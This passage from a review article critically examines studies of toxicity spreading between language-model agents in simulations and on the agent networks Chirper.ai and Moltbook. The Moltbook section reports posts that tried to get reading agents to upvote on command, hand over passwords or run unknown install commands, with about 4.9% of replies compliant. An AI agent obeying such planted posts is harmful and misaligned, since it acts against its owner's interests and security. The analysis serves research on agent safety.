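The studies also measure persuasion against different baselines. Breum and colleagues use an argument with no prescribed style, and the guard and prisoner experiment uses a pair of blank personas. A debate with a dishonest agent should be compared with a debate in a group without one. The same argument could look strong against one of these baselines and weak against another. A large effect can also be harmful, as when a group's accuracy falls, or beneficial, as when a Skeptic corrects an error by accepting climate science.

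Sample sizes are equally hard to compare. In the ship debates, 140 agents influence each other throughout a run, so ten runs provide ten independent observations of where a population ends up, not 1,400. *ElecTwit* has more than 125,000 technique labels but only 11 elections. Weighting each study by its number of agents or messages would make the simulations that produced the most text count far too much.

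Researchers could make future results comparable by recording several outcomes in the same simulation. For example, a voter in *ElecTwit* could answer the seven-option question from *Belief Cascades* before each poll, which would show how far its belief score has to move before its vote changes.

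## Other simulations of toxic messages between agents

The conversations in the guard and prisoner experiment were too short for the Granger test to reveal reactions between agents. Researchers can test for such reactions more clearly by making one agent toxic on purpose and measuring what the others write. These experiments show that toxicity spreads between agents, at least over a few messages. Toxic agents also win most of their debates with civil ones, probably because they rarely concede. It is more doubtful that simulated toxicity resembles that of real people, because the amount depends heavily on the prompt and the model.

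### Making one agent toxic on purpose

In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) simulated discussions like those on the forum Reddit. Each discussion begins with a real post from Reddit's politics section, and agents write the replies. The first agent to reply has a prompt telling it to be either hostile or constructive. The others have a generic prompt that doesn't mention toxicity. The researchers ran each discussion in both versions, with the same opening post, order of replies and random seed (the number that fixes the program's random draws).

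The hostile agent's own messages would raise the average toxicity even if nobody reacted to them, so the researchers leave them out. For a discussion that starts from post *s*, they calculate

μ(*s*) = (sum of the toxicity scores of the other agents' messages)/(number of those messages)

in each version and take the difference:

Δμ(*s*) = μ<sub>toxic</sub>(*s*) − μ<sub>neutral</sub>(*s*)

Suppose three other agents score 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10 after a hostile first reply, and 0.02, 0.01 and 0.03 after a constructive one. The averages are 0.30 and 0.02, so the effect is 0.28. If the first agent's own messages scored 0.95 and 0.01, including them would raise the difference to about 0.45, but much of that difference would come from the hostile agent simply following its instructions.

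Some of the difference within a single pair is still chance, because once the two versions contain different text, the same random draw can select different words. The researchers therefore averaged over 200 pairs. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini in a short chain, where each message answers the one before. The last column gives the toxicity of the final message in the hostile version.

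| What each agent reads | Average effect | Toxicity of final message |
|---|---|---|
| The whole discussion | 0.268 | 0.143 |
| Only the message it answers | 0.166 | 0.017 |
| The message it answers and a running summary | 0.168 | 0.147 |
| Only a running summary | 0.012 | 0.033 |

Agents that read the whole discussion had an average toxicity of only 0.0008 when the first reply was constructive. The presence of a hostile agent therefore caused almost all the toxicity in the hostile version. That toxicity was unevenly distributed, with the most toxic 5% of messages scoring above 0.93.

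When agents read only the message they answer, the last agent in the chain never sees the original insult, and its reply is almost civil. The toxicity seems to fade as it passes from agent to agent. It lasts much longer when every agent can read the original insult. The agents therefore seem to react to the insult itself more than they pick up toxicity from one another.

The effect also depends on the shape of the discussion. When agents could read everything, it was 0.268 in the chain, 0.107 in a branching tree, and 0.025 when each message received five replies. These figures are averages, though, and the trees that Wang and colleagues describe have 40 messages while the chain has only four, so one hostile reply adds roughly five times as much total toxicity to a tree as to the chain.

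Because only the first agent's prompt differs between the versions, this is good evidence that the agent's hostility caused the change. It doesn't show which part of the hostile message mattered. A hostile reply probably disagrees more strongly than a constructive one, and disagreement alone might make the discussion harsher. A third version with blunt disagreement but no insults would separate the effect of the insults from that of the disagreement. The scores come from a single classifier, Detoxify, which may misjudge quoted insults.

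### What a summary carries forward

Many systems shorten a long conversation into a summary, which later agents read instead of the full text. Wang and colleagues found that these summaries can look harmless and still influence what agents write. For example, a hostile exchange might become "the discussion has become heated, with participants expressing strong disagreement". When agents read both a summary and the previous message, the summaries in the hostile version had an average toxicity score of 0.085. None reached the usual threshold of 0.5, so a filter that applied this threshold only to the summaries would have passed them all.

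Adding a summary to the previous message hardly changed the average effect, but it raised the toxicity of the final message from 0.017 to 0.147. The summary apparently prolongs the conflict after the insult itself is no longer visible.

The effect of a summary alone is much less certain because the published numbers conflict. The paper reports both an average effect and a "sub-threshold propagation gap", which is the difference in toxicity between the two versions, counting only messages that follow a summary scoring below the threshold. Every summary scored below the threshold, so the two measures should be close. Yet for agents that read only a summary, the average effect is 0.012 and the gap is 0.097. The paper also reports a 95th percentile of toxicity of 0.68 in this condition. If 5% of messages score at least 0.68, the average toxicity must be at least 0.034, which doesn't fit an effect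 of 0.012 unless the constructive version was unusually toxic.

One of the proposed remedies has a similar problem. Rewriting any summary that scored above 0.5 reduced the average effect from 0.168 to 0.024, even though no summary had scored that high before the remedy. A more direct remedy, rewriting toxic messages before adding them to the transcript or the summary, reduced the effect to 0.007. This result is easier to understand, because other agents have little to react to if they never read the insults.

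### A correlation between messages and replies

*Evaluating Online Moderation Via LLM-Powered Counterfactual Simulations* (Fidone, Passaro and Guidotti, 2026) studies the spread of toxicity in a larger group. Its simulator, COSMOS, has 30 agents with demographic profiles and personality traits that match patterns in survey and Reddit data. At each of 50 steps, every agent writes either a new post on an assigned topic or a comment on an existing message. The agents run on an uncensored version of the model SOLAR-10B.

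Over five runs, the toxicity of comments had a Spearman correlation of 0.39 with the toxicity of the messages they answered. This statistic, which compares the rank order of the scores, would be 1 if a more toxic message always got a more toxic reply and 0 if there were no such tendency. Fidone and colleagues take the correlation as proof that the agents influence each other.

A shared topic could produce the same correlation without any influence. Suppose half of all threads are about abortion and half about gardening. In the abortion threads 70% of messages are toxic, in the gardening threads 10% are, and the tone of a message doesn't affect the reply. Toxic messages would get a toxic reply 62.5% of the time, and harmless messages would get one 25% of the time, because most toxic messages are about abortion. The correlation is 0.375, almost the same as in COSMOS. The simulator's topics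 include abortion, and every agent that comments also reads the post that started the thread.

The prompt may also have contributed. Fidone and colleagues tested three versions and chose one that tells agents to adjust their use of toxic language to the information they receive. That information includes the message they are answering, so an agent that answers an insult with an insult may partly be following instructions.

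COSMOS does rule out the explanation that like-minded agents seek each other out, because the program chooses which message each agent answers and favours recent ones. On a real network, toxic users might gather in the same threads, although *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) found less of this among agents on the network Chirper.ai than among people.

Wang and colleagues' paired difference is stronger evidence because both versions start from the same post, so the effect of a contentious topic cancels out. It also measures the size of the effect on the toxicity scale. A correlation of 0.39 measures how consistently toxic messages and toxic replies go together, not how much more toxic the replies are.

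Fidone and colleagues also ran the simulation with only the five most toxic agents and the least toxic one. It lasted 250 steps, which gives about as many messages as 30 agents write in 50 steps. The agents, including the least toxic one, became more toxic than they had been in the full group. Their profiles stayed the same, so the change of group is the most likely cause, though each agent also wrote five times as many messages. Repeating the run with the six least toxic agents would show whether the longer run alone has this effect.

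### What moderation changed

COSMOS was designed to test moderation, and for this it uses a paired comparison. The program runs a counterfactual simulation alongside each ordinary one, with the same agents acting in the same order but a moderator responding to toxic messages. The moderator can ban an agent or send it a message, which the agent then remembers. A milder message from a warned agent may also lead to a milder reply from an agent that was never warned.

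The table shows averages of the published results. The changes in toxicity for bans come from four of the five runs. The last column is calculated from the other two columns.

| Moderation strategy | Change in total toxicity | Messages lost | Change in average toxicity of remaining messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same warning for everyone | −2% | 0% | −2% |
| Personalized warning, tone left open | −8% | 0% | −8% |
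| Personalized warning, empathetic | −3% | 0% | −3% |
| Personalized warning, authoritative | −2% | 0% | −2% |
| Ban after second toxic message | −52% | 45% | about −13% |
| Ban after third | −38% | 32% | about −9% |
| Ban after fifth | −22% | 16% | about −7% |
| Ban after ninth | −6% | 4% | about −2% |

Bans appear to reduce total toxicity far more than warnings do, mostly because they remove messages. The strictest ban halves total toxicity but also deletes nearly half of the conversation, including many harmless messages. The remaining messages are only about 13% less toxic on average. The best kind of warning achieves more than half of that 13% reduction without removing any messages.

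The differences between warnings are small and vary from run to run. The standard warning was followed by more toxicity in two of the five runs. The personalized warning with no fixed tone led to statistically significant reductions in four runs, but three of these were significant only at the lenient 10% level. The results weakly support Fidone and colleagues' conclusion that personalized moderation works better, and only for one of the three personalized versions.

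The counterfactual threads could also test toxicity contagion better than the correlation does. In an example from the paper, an agent that had received no warning wrote a milder reply because the message it was answering had become milder. Averaging such changes over all the agents that never received a warning would isolate the effect of one agent on another. The totals in the table combine this effect with the warnings' direct effect on toxic agents.

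### Whether toxicity wins debates

In *The High Cost of Incivility* (Mangold, 2025), two agents debate a proposal, such as banning gambling. One argues for it and the other against it, and each tries to convince the other. In some debates, a randomly chosen agent also has a toxic prompt. The mild version makes the agent sarcastic and smug, the moderate version has it dismiss its opponent's arguments as idiotic or irrelevant, and the heavy version has it insult its opponent. A debate ends when one agent writes "convinced" or when a third agent, the moderator, decides that the two agree.

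Civil debates lasted 9.40 arguments on average. Debates with a mildly toxic agent lasted 11.30 (20% longer), and those with a moderately toxic agent lasted 11.75 (25% longer). Mangold left out debates with a heavily toxic agent because the model refused to continue too many of them. He interprets the extra arguments as time lost to incivility, as when a rude colleague makes a meeting run over.

In *Beyond Inefficiency*, Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026) added two models, ran about 1,000 debates for each level of toxicity, and recorded who won. The win rates in the table depend slightly on which side the toxic agent took.

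| Model | Longer with mild toxicity | Moderate | Heavy | Toxic agent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | 22% | 25% | not tested | 60–61% |
| GPT-OSS (120 billion) | 42% | 63% | 74% | 61–64% |
| Mistral (24 billion) | 83% | 58% | 143% | 74–75% |

The paper suggests that smaller models are more sensitive to toxicity, but three models from different developers are too few to show this. Moderate toxicity also prolonged GPT-OSS's debates more than those of the smaller Mistral. Speaking first was an advantage too. With LLaMA and GPT-OSS, the first speaker won 66% to 69% of debates, more than the toxic agent did.

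Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold conclude that toxic behaviour makes an agent more persuasive. But a toxic agent can win because its opponent gives in more readily or because it gives in less readily itself. Combining win rates with debate lengths helps distinguish these explanations.

If every debate ends when one agent concedes, each agent should concede in about half of the civil debates. LLaMA's civil debates averaged 9.45 arguments in this study, so each agent should concede 5.3 times per 100 arguments (0.5/9.45). Its toxic debates averaged about 11.65 arguments. The opponent conceded in about 61% of them, or 5.2 times per 100 arguments (0.61/11.65), and the toxic agent conceded in the other 39%, or 3.4 times per 100 arguments. The same calculation for all three models, pooling the levels of toxicity, gives these rates.

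| Model | Either agent in a civil debate | Toxic agent's opponent | Toxic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| GPT-OSS | 6.5 | 5.1 | 3.1 |
| Mistral | 6.0 | 4.6 | 1.6 |

For every model, the toxic agent's opponent conceded no more readily than an agent in a civil debate, and for GPT-OSS and Mistral it conceded less readily. The toxic agents won because they conceded so rarely, which is unsurprising given that they were prompted to dismiss every argument. Their reluctance to concede would also make the debates longer. These rates are approximate because the paper doesn't explain how the winner is chosen when the moderator ends a debate.

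A toxic agent still wins more often, which may be all that matters to whoever uses it. But this advantage may depend on debates having no limit on length. If every debate stopped after eight arguments, an agent could no longer win just by outlasting its opponent. Asking both agents for their opinions at that point would show whether the toxic one had changed its opponent's mind.

The paper also reports that moderate and heavy toxicity were less successful than mild toxicity with GPT-OSS, but its figures don't show whether this is true. At the heavy level, for example, it gives win rates of 44% for the side in favour and 56% for the side against. The two rates add up to 100% at every level, including the one with no toxic agent, so they seem to show how often each side won, regardless of which agent was toxic.

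### Why the prison experiment seems to disagree

In the guard and prisoner experiment, successful conversations were less toxic than unsuccessful ones, and abusive guards granted fewer requests. This seems to contradict the results of the debates, but the two set-ups differ in the balance of power between the agents, the task and the rule for judging the outcome.

In the prison simulation, most of the hostility came from the guard, the agent the prisoner was trying to persuade. The debaters, by contrast, are equals, and either can concede. A prisoner also needs a favour from the agent it might insult, while a debater only needs its opponent to abandon an assigned position.

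The prison conversations had a fixed length, and persuasion counted as a failure if the guard had not given in by the end. The debates instead continued until the agents reached a conclusion, so an agent could win by refusing to give in.

Both results may occur because toxic agents yield less, which would lower the prisoner's success rate in the prison simulation and raise the toxic agent's win rate in a debate. Neither result shows that insulting an agent makes it more willing to agree. The closest test in the prison simulation compares rebellious and peaceful prisoners, and the rebellious ones did slightly worse when the guard was respectful.

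A better test would have one agent ask for something that only the other can grant, fix the number of messages, and make only the asking agent toxic. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold plan to add unequal roles, such as manager and subordinate, which would make their debates more like the prison simulation.

### Whether simulated users are as toxic as real ones

None of these experiments shows that people would react in the same way. Nudo and colleagues tested the more basic question of whether agents that play particular people are about as toxic as those people. They could compare the two because the agents answered the same posts as the real users of X. They used six models from the Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek families and counted a reply as toxic if its toxicity score exceeded 0.6.

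The researchers gave the agents either a bare prompt, with only a score for the user's political leaning, or a richer one, with the user's name, profile text and 30 past tweets. About 5% of the real users' replies were toxic. With the bare prompt, only a small fraction of each of the six models' replies were toxic. With the richer prompt, toxicity increased, and the two Google models exceeded the human level.

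Nudo and colleagues also compared the toxicity of each simulated reply with that of the user's 30 tweets in the prompt. If 24 of the 30 tweets are no more toxic than the reply, the reply is at the 80th percentile. An agent that imitated its user faithfully should produce replies spread over the whole range, with an average near the 50th percentile. Almost all the models tended to score higher than that. The Google models produced an unusually large number of replies at the 100th percentile, meaning the replies were at least as toxic as every one of the user's 30 tweets.

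The researchers call this "generative exaggeration" and found it in other traits too. For example, the rainbow emoji appeared nearly 20 times as often in DeepSeek's tweets as in those of real users. The toxicity comparison could overstate the exaggeration, however, because people may be harsher when they answer a political post than in their other tweets. Even a faithful agent could then score above the 50th percentile. Ranking the user's real reply against the same 30 tweets would show how much of the excess is exaggeration.

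COSMOS shows a similar pattern. More agreeable Reddit users write less toxic messages, with a correlation of −0.18 among real users and −0.32 among the agents. The agents' correlations with toxicity are also stronger for conscientiousness (−0.16 against −0.11) and neuroticism (0.07 against 0.04). Fidone and colleagues consider the agents believable because their correlations have the same signs as those among real users. But the agents also seem to follow their assigned personalities more closely than people follow theirs.

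The overall amount of toxicity is weaker evidence of realism, because researchers can adjust it. Fidone and colleagues compared the output of three candidate prompts with real Reddit messages using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The divergence was 1.37 for a prompt that didn't mention toxic language, 0.57 for one that explicitly allowed it, and 0.07 for the one they chose. COSMOS therefore matches Reddit's toxicity levels partly because the researchers chose a prompt whose output matched them.

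Safety training complicates the comparison further, because the amount of simulated hostility depends partly on how researchers handle refusals. Mangold lost the most toxic debates to refusals, while Fidone and colleagues avoided them by using an uncensored model. In *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026), Huang first asked agents to play a user and decide whether to share a hateful post. They refused so often that harmless posts spread far more than hateful ones. Huang then asked the model to predict the probability that the user would share the post, which reduced the problem.

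### The spread of hateful posts on Bluesky

Huang studied how hateful posts spread, using agents that write no messages of their own. Huang collected four posts from the social network Bluesky, each with between 2,200 and 4,000 reposts. Three attacked transgender people, Muslims and diversity programmes, and the fourth was a harmless post about entertainment. Each agent received a real user's profile, including the user's community, stance and past engagement with hateful content, along with information about neighbouring accounts. GPT-4o-mini then estimated how likely that user was to share the post.

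In the simulation, 98% to 100% of the accounts that shared the hateful posts were hostile to the group or cause under attack, compared with 97.4% to 99.7% on Bluesky. Almost any way of choosing accounts from the simulated network would match Bluesky about this closely, because the network contains only accounts that shared the post in reality, and nearly all of them were hostile. Simple rules that don't use a language model missed the real share by 0.66 to 0.69 percentage points on average, while the agents missed it by 1.00.

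The agents reproduced the pattern of spread more closely than the simple rules did. Huang measured the pattern with structural virality, the average number of steps between two accounts in the tree of reposts. The hateful posts had values between 2.2 and 2.5 because most people shared the original directly, while the harmless post spread through long chains and had a value of 14.8. The agents' average error on the hateful posts was 0.73, compared with about 1.06 for the simple rules. But a single language model with no user profiles had an error of 0.57, so the detailed profiles did not improve this result.

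Huang also used the simulation to test warning labels. Labels made the post about transgender people spread 29% to 48% further, whatever their wording or position, but changed the spread of the post about Muslims by less than 2%. Huang considers this consistent with the implied truth effect, in which people trust unlabelled headlines more when other headlines carry warnings. That effect concerns posts without labels, but here the labelled post itself spread further. Without data on how people responded to labels on these posts, the result could just as well come from how GPT-4o-mini interprets a warning in its prompt.

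Three further hateful posts from Bluesky would have been a harder test for the agents. Only 0.9% to 20.4% of the accounts that shared them were hostile to the targets, and many users shared them to object. Each of Huang's four main findings about real hateful posts held for only three of the six posts. Huang suggests that the original three expressed hatred indirectly, while the others were openly violent or confrontational, but made this distinction only after the extra data came in. The published simulation results cover only the original three posts, so they don't show whether the agents could distinguish users who share a hateful post because they agree with it from users who share it to object.

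## Toxic and manipulative messages on networks of agents

Chirper.ai and Moltbook are social networks whose users are language-model agents, and their records show what agents write to each other outside the laboratory. On both, toxic comments seem more common under toxic posts than under other posts, as the simulations would suggest. The reason is much harder to establish, because nobody assigned the agents to read particular posts, and people write the agents' instructions and sometimes the posts.

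### Who sets up the agents

Chirper.ai opened in 2023 and resembles X. A person creates an agent by writing a backstory that describes its personality and interests. The platform then repeatedly prompts the agent to choose an action from a list, such as posting, replying, following another agent or searching for posts on a subject. For *Harm in AI-Driven Societies* (2026), Coppolillo, Luceri and Ferrara collected about 10.4 million posts and comments from 75,000 agents made by more than 30,000 people. Two models that are now old, Nous-Capybara and GPT-3.5-Turbo, wrote over 80% of the content.

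Moltbook opened in January 2026 and resembles Reddit. Its agents typically run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that a person installs on a computer. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), an agent joins when its owner adds a file of Moltbook instructions. Every 30 minutes, the agent then downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and carries it out, which can mean reading the feed, commenting or posting. The agent also follows files in which its owner sets its beliefs, manner and posting rules. Meta acquired Moltbook in March 2026, according to a Reuters report that Zerhoudi and colleagues cite. The data in the studies discussed here end by 9 March, so they offer little evidence about Moltbook under Meta.

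Wang and colleagues reran a simulated discussion with a different first reply. Researchers can't do this on a live network, where they can only compare agents that happened to answer toxic posts with agents that answered other posts.

### Toxic replies on Chirper.ai

Coppolillo and colleagues treat each post that an agent comments on as a stimulus and the comment as its response. They don't know what else the agent read, because Chirper.ai doesn't document how it selects posts for its agents. They tried to infer this from the accounts each agent followed, but found no meaningful link between those accounts and what the agent liked or commented on. The data therefore exclude cases where an agent reads an insult without commenting on it.

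Coppolillo and colleagues scored about 8 million English texts with the classifier Detoxify and called the top 10% toxic. This threshold is relative, so a tenth of the texts would count as toxic on any network, however polite. *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023), an early study of Chirper.ai, found that over 97% of content scored below 0.5, the usual threshold. If the texts in the later study had similar scores, at least seven in ten of those labelled toxic would fall below 0.5. Coppolillo and colleagues report that their findings were the same with a threshold of 0.5.

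Toxic replies were significantly more likely after toxic posts. The audit shows this with curves and significance tests but gives no single figure for the increase. It also reports that most toxic replies followed toxic posts, so we can roughly estimate a minimum. If 10% of the posts that agents answered were toxic, a toxic reply would be at least nine times as likely after a toxic post as after a harmless one. If agents preferred to answer provocative posts and 30% of the answered posts were toxic, it would be at least 2.3 times as likely.

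The audit's second claim, that repeated exposure makes agents more toxic, has much weaker support. Its main evidence is that the probability of a toxic response rises with the number of posts an agent has answered and reaches 1 after about 150. However, the curve is a cumulative distribution, which can only rise. Suppose that every comment an agent writes has a 5% chance of being toxic, whatever the agent has read before. The chance that it has written at least one toxic comment is

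1 − 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>

after *n* comments, or 40% after 10, 92% after 50 and over 99.9% after 150. This agent never changes, but its curve looks like the one in the audit. The curve also rose when agents answered only harmless posts, which fits this explanation.

The same problem affects the audit's predictions. A classifier used the number of toxic posts an agent had answered to predict whether the agent had ever written a toxic comment, and it was right 87% of the time. Always guessing "yes" would have been right 61% of the time. But most agents that answer many toxic posts also write many comments, so they have had more chances to write a toxic one. The fair comparison would be a classifier that uses only the total number of comments each agent wrote.

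Coppolillo and colleagues also distinguish between induced and spontaneous toxicity. The induced rate is the share of an agent's replies to toxic posts that were themselves toxic. The spontaneous rate is the share of its toxic replies that went to harmless posts. The two rates had a correlation of −0.81. They interpret this as a sign that some agents are mostly toxic in response to others, while different agents are toxic without provocation.

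Much of that correlation probably comes from the definitions. An agent might answer ten toxic posts and also send five toxic replies to harmless ones. If it is toxic to one of the ten, its induced rate is 10% and its spontaneous rate is 83%, because five of its six toxic replies went to harmless posts. If it is toxic to five of the ten, both rates are 50%. The spontaneous rate falls although the agent treats harmless posts exactly as before. A better measure would be an agent's rate of toxic replies to toxic posts minus its rate of toxic replies to harmless ones. This would also remove the effect of a hostile backstory, because it compares each agent with itself.

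Backstories explain some of the toxicity. Coppolillo and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to check the backstories of agents that had been toxic both with and without provocation for explicit requests for toxic content, and about 68% contained none. They take this as support for the influence of exposure. But a backstory can make an agent hostile without asking for toxicity, for example by describing a bitter rival or a ruthless pirate. The underlying model could also matter, since some models refuse far less often than others.

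### Who posts toxic messages on Chirper.ai

*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* covers 7 million posts by 32,000 Chirper.ai agents over about a year. In that time, 31% of the agents posted something toxic at least once. A share that large can result from a low rate of toxic posts, because the agents averaged about 220 posts each. If one post in 600 is toxic, an agent with that many posts has a 31% chance of at least one toxic post.

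Most of the toxic posts came from the many agents that each published a moderate number. The 2023 study reported that a small proportion of accounts produced a considerable amount of the toxic content. The two findings may describe different periods, since the earlier study dates from the network's first months. One study also averages the toxicity of everything an account publishes, while the other counts posts above a threshold.

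Toxic agents received slightly more engagement (likes, views and comments) than agents that had never posted anything toxic, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. This could be because agents that post often are more likely both to become known and to have written at least one toxic post. Comparing posts by the same agent avoids this problem. For 80% of toxic agents, the harmless posts drew slightly more engagement than the toxic ones, while for the other 20%, the toxic posts drew far more. It would be useful to know whether these 20% had something in common, such as a subject or a group of followers, because an operator who wanted attention could copy it.

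### How much of Moltbook is harmful

Zerhoudi and colleagues sorted 2.5 million Moltbook posts and comments into five levels: safe, edgy, toxic, manipulative and malicious. They classed 27.6% as toxic, manipulative or malicious. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) uses nearly the same definitions and gives a figure of 18.3%. The toxic level covers harassment, insults and hate. The manipulative level covers love-bombing, appeals to fear, demands for obedience and anti-human rhetoric, and the malicious level covers scams, password theft and instructions for abuse.

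| | Zerhoudi and colleagues | *When Agents Talk* |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Posts and comments, to 9 March | Posts only, to 13 February |
| Classifier | Similarity to labelled examples | Language model |
| Toxic | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| Manipulative | 17.3% | 12.9% |
| Malicious | 7.2% | 1.5% |
| Total | 27.6% | 18.3% |

The studies almost agree about toxicity, and nearly all of the gap between them comes from the other two categories. Part of the gap may be real, because comments differ from posts and Moltbook had a surge of cryptocurrency promotion after data collection for *When Agents Talk* ended.

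The classifiers probably account for some of it too. Zerhoudi and colleagues started from 44,376 posts that two experts had labelled. They converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, summarized each label as 20 typical points, and gave each new text the label of the nearest point. Rare and common labels have the same number of points, so the method doesn't account for how rare malicious posts are. It may also label posts by subject rather than intention, because an honest post about tokens resembles a token scam. This might be why it classed 48% of economic content as malicious. In *When Agents Talk*, a language model read each post, and a security specialist then checked the ones it flagged as malicious.

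The manipulative category is the least certain in both studies. *When Agents Talk* acknowledges that it may be too broad, and its reviewers disagreed with the classifier most often on this category. An agent musing about independence from humans can count as manipulative even if it isn't trying to get anyone to do anything. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 38% of the content about agents' own identity is classified as manipulative.

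*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) searched the first nine days of data for keywords and found harmful behaviours in 7.5% of posts and 3.5% of comments. A narrower search found attacks in about 4% of all content. Keyword searches miss threats made in polite language, and they can flag warnings about scams as well as the scams themselves.

Some of the attacks are direct attempts to persuade the reading agent to act. One post told agents to "Execute these 3 upvotes right now", and others asked for passwords or offered a command that would install unknown software on the owner's computer. Zhang and colleagues classed 4.9% of the responses to attacks as compliant, 7.5% as defensive and 17% as philosophical discussion of the attack. The 4.9% is the closest figure to a persuasion success rate on Moltbook, but it is based on replies, and an agent may write "done" without acting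 or run the command without replying.

### Toxic comments under toxic posts

On Moltbook, 29.8% of toxic comments appeared under toxic posts, which is a very high proportion given how rare toxic posts are. Zerhoudi and colleagues nevertheless conclude from this figure that toxicity comes mostly from the commenter and depends little on the post. The last column of this table gives estimates, based on the published shares, of how much more likely each kind of comment is under a post of the same kind than under any other post. The estimates assume that each kind of post receives comments in proportion to its share of all content.

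| Label | Share of all content | Such comments under a post with the same label | Times as likely there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 39.2% | 61.0% | 2.4 |
| Edgy | 33.2% | 59.2% | 2.9 |
| Toxic | 3.1% | 29.8% | 13 |
| Manipulative | 17.3% | 38.9% | 3.0 |
| Malicious | 7.2% | 19.9% | 3.2 |

By this measure, toxicity depends on the post more than any other label does.

Toxic comments could cluster under toxic posts because they share a topic, without any influence, as the example of abortion and gardening threads showed for COSMOS. On Moltbook, 36% of political content is toxic, compared with 0.5% of content about technology. The published rates for the nine topics allow a rough test. If every comment had the same topic as its post, and their tone were otherwise unrelated, about 6% of toxic comments would appear under toxic posts. The actual share is five times that, so these broad topics explain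 little of the pattern. The calculation is approximate, partly because the topic table implies about 53,000 toxic items, while the paper's total is 78,110.

Narrower topics could explain more of the link between toxic posts and toxic replies, since one political thread may be about a tax and another about a massacre. Agents also reply to themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that 8% of replies were to the agent's own content, and an agent configured to be hostile would be toxic in both the post and the reply. Excluding these replies and comparing threads on the same narrow subject would give a better estimate of how much a toxic post contributes to toxicity in the replies.

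### A few accounts and the people behind them

Ten of the 30,528 authors in the Moltbook data produced 20.5% of all toxic, manipulative and malicious items. The harmful share of each author's output implies that these ten wrote about 276,000 items in all, or 11% of the total. Removing everything they wrote would cut the number of harmful items by about a fifth, but would lower the harmful share of Moltbook only from 27.6% to about 24.7%.

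Six of the ten have similar harmful shares, between 63% and 66%. One person may have configured all six, or six people may have used the same model and similar prompts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99.99% of the X accounts linked to Moltbook agents controlled only one agent, which suggests independent owners, though a person can have several X accounts. Zhang and colleagues looked for shared naming patterns, duplicate text and simultaneous activity, and found signs of coordination in 13.7% of agents. In the largest operation, 136 agent names posted an identical message 2,411 times.

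A person can also bypass the agents and post from a script. *When Agents Talk* describes two floods of spam on 31 January 2026, probably by a single operator, with 7,179 posts in total. Almost 5,000 of them appeared within one minute, and many carried the slogan "No more humans". If the classifier flagged them all, they make up 17% of the harmful posts in the study, and without them the harmful share would be 15.6% instead of 18.3%. It would be a serious mistake to read the slogan as an opinion spreading among agents.

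It is unclear how many of the other posts people wrote. *When Agents Talk* cites an estimate that people may have influenced a majority of active accounts. Zhang and colleagues point out that activity peaks during North American and European business hours, and infer that people run most of the agents interactively. That is plausible, but the peaks could also arise because OpenClaw runs on its owner's computer, so an agent stops posting when the owner closes the laptop for the night.

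Votes are no more reliable than posts as a sign of what agents think. According to Zhang and colleagues, attack posts had an average score of 309, six times that of other posts, and they conclude that Moltbook's ranking rewards attacks. However, four posts with scores between 586,000 and 731,000 account for more than half of the attack posts' total. Without them, the average would be at most 136, or 2.6 times that of other posts. Each of those four scores is more than 20 times the number of agents in the data, 27,269. Another post from the same days explained how to cast many votes at once through a flaw in the voting system, so someone may well have inflated the four scores.

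### Whether the agents change one another

If agents influence each other, their writing should change depending on which agents they interact with. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found almost no evidence of this on Moltbook. The average meaning of each day's posts quickly became nearly constant, while individual posts remained very different from one another. Agents didn't adapt to feedback or to the agents they interacted with. Li and colleagues attribute how an agent's posts change to its model or its initial prompt.

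*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* found that agents' posts on Chirper.ai moved away from their backstories, and that connected agents became about six times as similar over a year. Agents without a backstory showed the same pattern. Connected agents may have influenced each other, but they could also have become more alike because all agents drifted towards one style. Consistent with such a drift, the posts became easier for a detector to recognize as machine-written. Measuring unconnected pairs over the same months would show how much of the change is general drift.

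Time is another likely reason for the difference. Chirper.ai's agents had a year, whereas Li and colleagues published their study within about a month of Moltbook's opening. Few Moltbook agents stay long enough to be socialized. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 93% of agents that had acted at least five times stopped before the end of the 40 days of data. They also found that 91% of authors never commented in their own threads, and that in 86% of threads with comments, no comment received a reply.

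These short threads also limit the comparison with the simulations. The pattern under toxic posts on Chirper.ai and Moltbook agrees with the paired experiment by Wang and colleagues, but only for a single step, from a post to its comment. Most Moltbook threads have no second step through which toxicity could spread. The lack of lasting adaptation does not contradict the experiment, because an agent can answer an insult with an insult and be civil in the next thread. The prison simulation is closer to the findings about owners, since the guard's prompt affected toxicity more than any other factor that varied there.

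The clearest changes on Moltbook followed changes to its instructions for agents. Around 1 March 2026, the platform rewrote its checklist and told agents not to post merely because time had passed. The number of posts fell by 48% over the next few days. Before-and-after comparisons can mislead, though. After Moltbook told agents on 14 February to stop promoting cryptocurrency in its main community, the number of such posts there fell by 83%, but their share of the community's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, because other posts declined almost as steeply. Had the share stayed the same, the number of cryptocurrency promotions would still have fallen by about 80%.

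Because every agent fetches the checklist from one server, Moltbook could run a controlled experiment on toxicity. It could hide toxic posts from a random half of its agents for a month and compare what the two halves write in threads where no toxic post was ever visible. A difference would be evidence that toxic posts have a lasting influence, regardless of who wrote the agents' prompts.

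## Experiments in which models try to persuade people

In short text conversations, AI systems have changed people's minds more than champion debaters did and raised more money than professional fundraisers. But most of the change in opinion disappeared within months, and chatbots that tried to make Reddit users less toxic had no detectable effect. The results of these experiments on people can be compared with those of the simulations, though most of the experiments don't distinguish persuasion by good reasons from manipulation.

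### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

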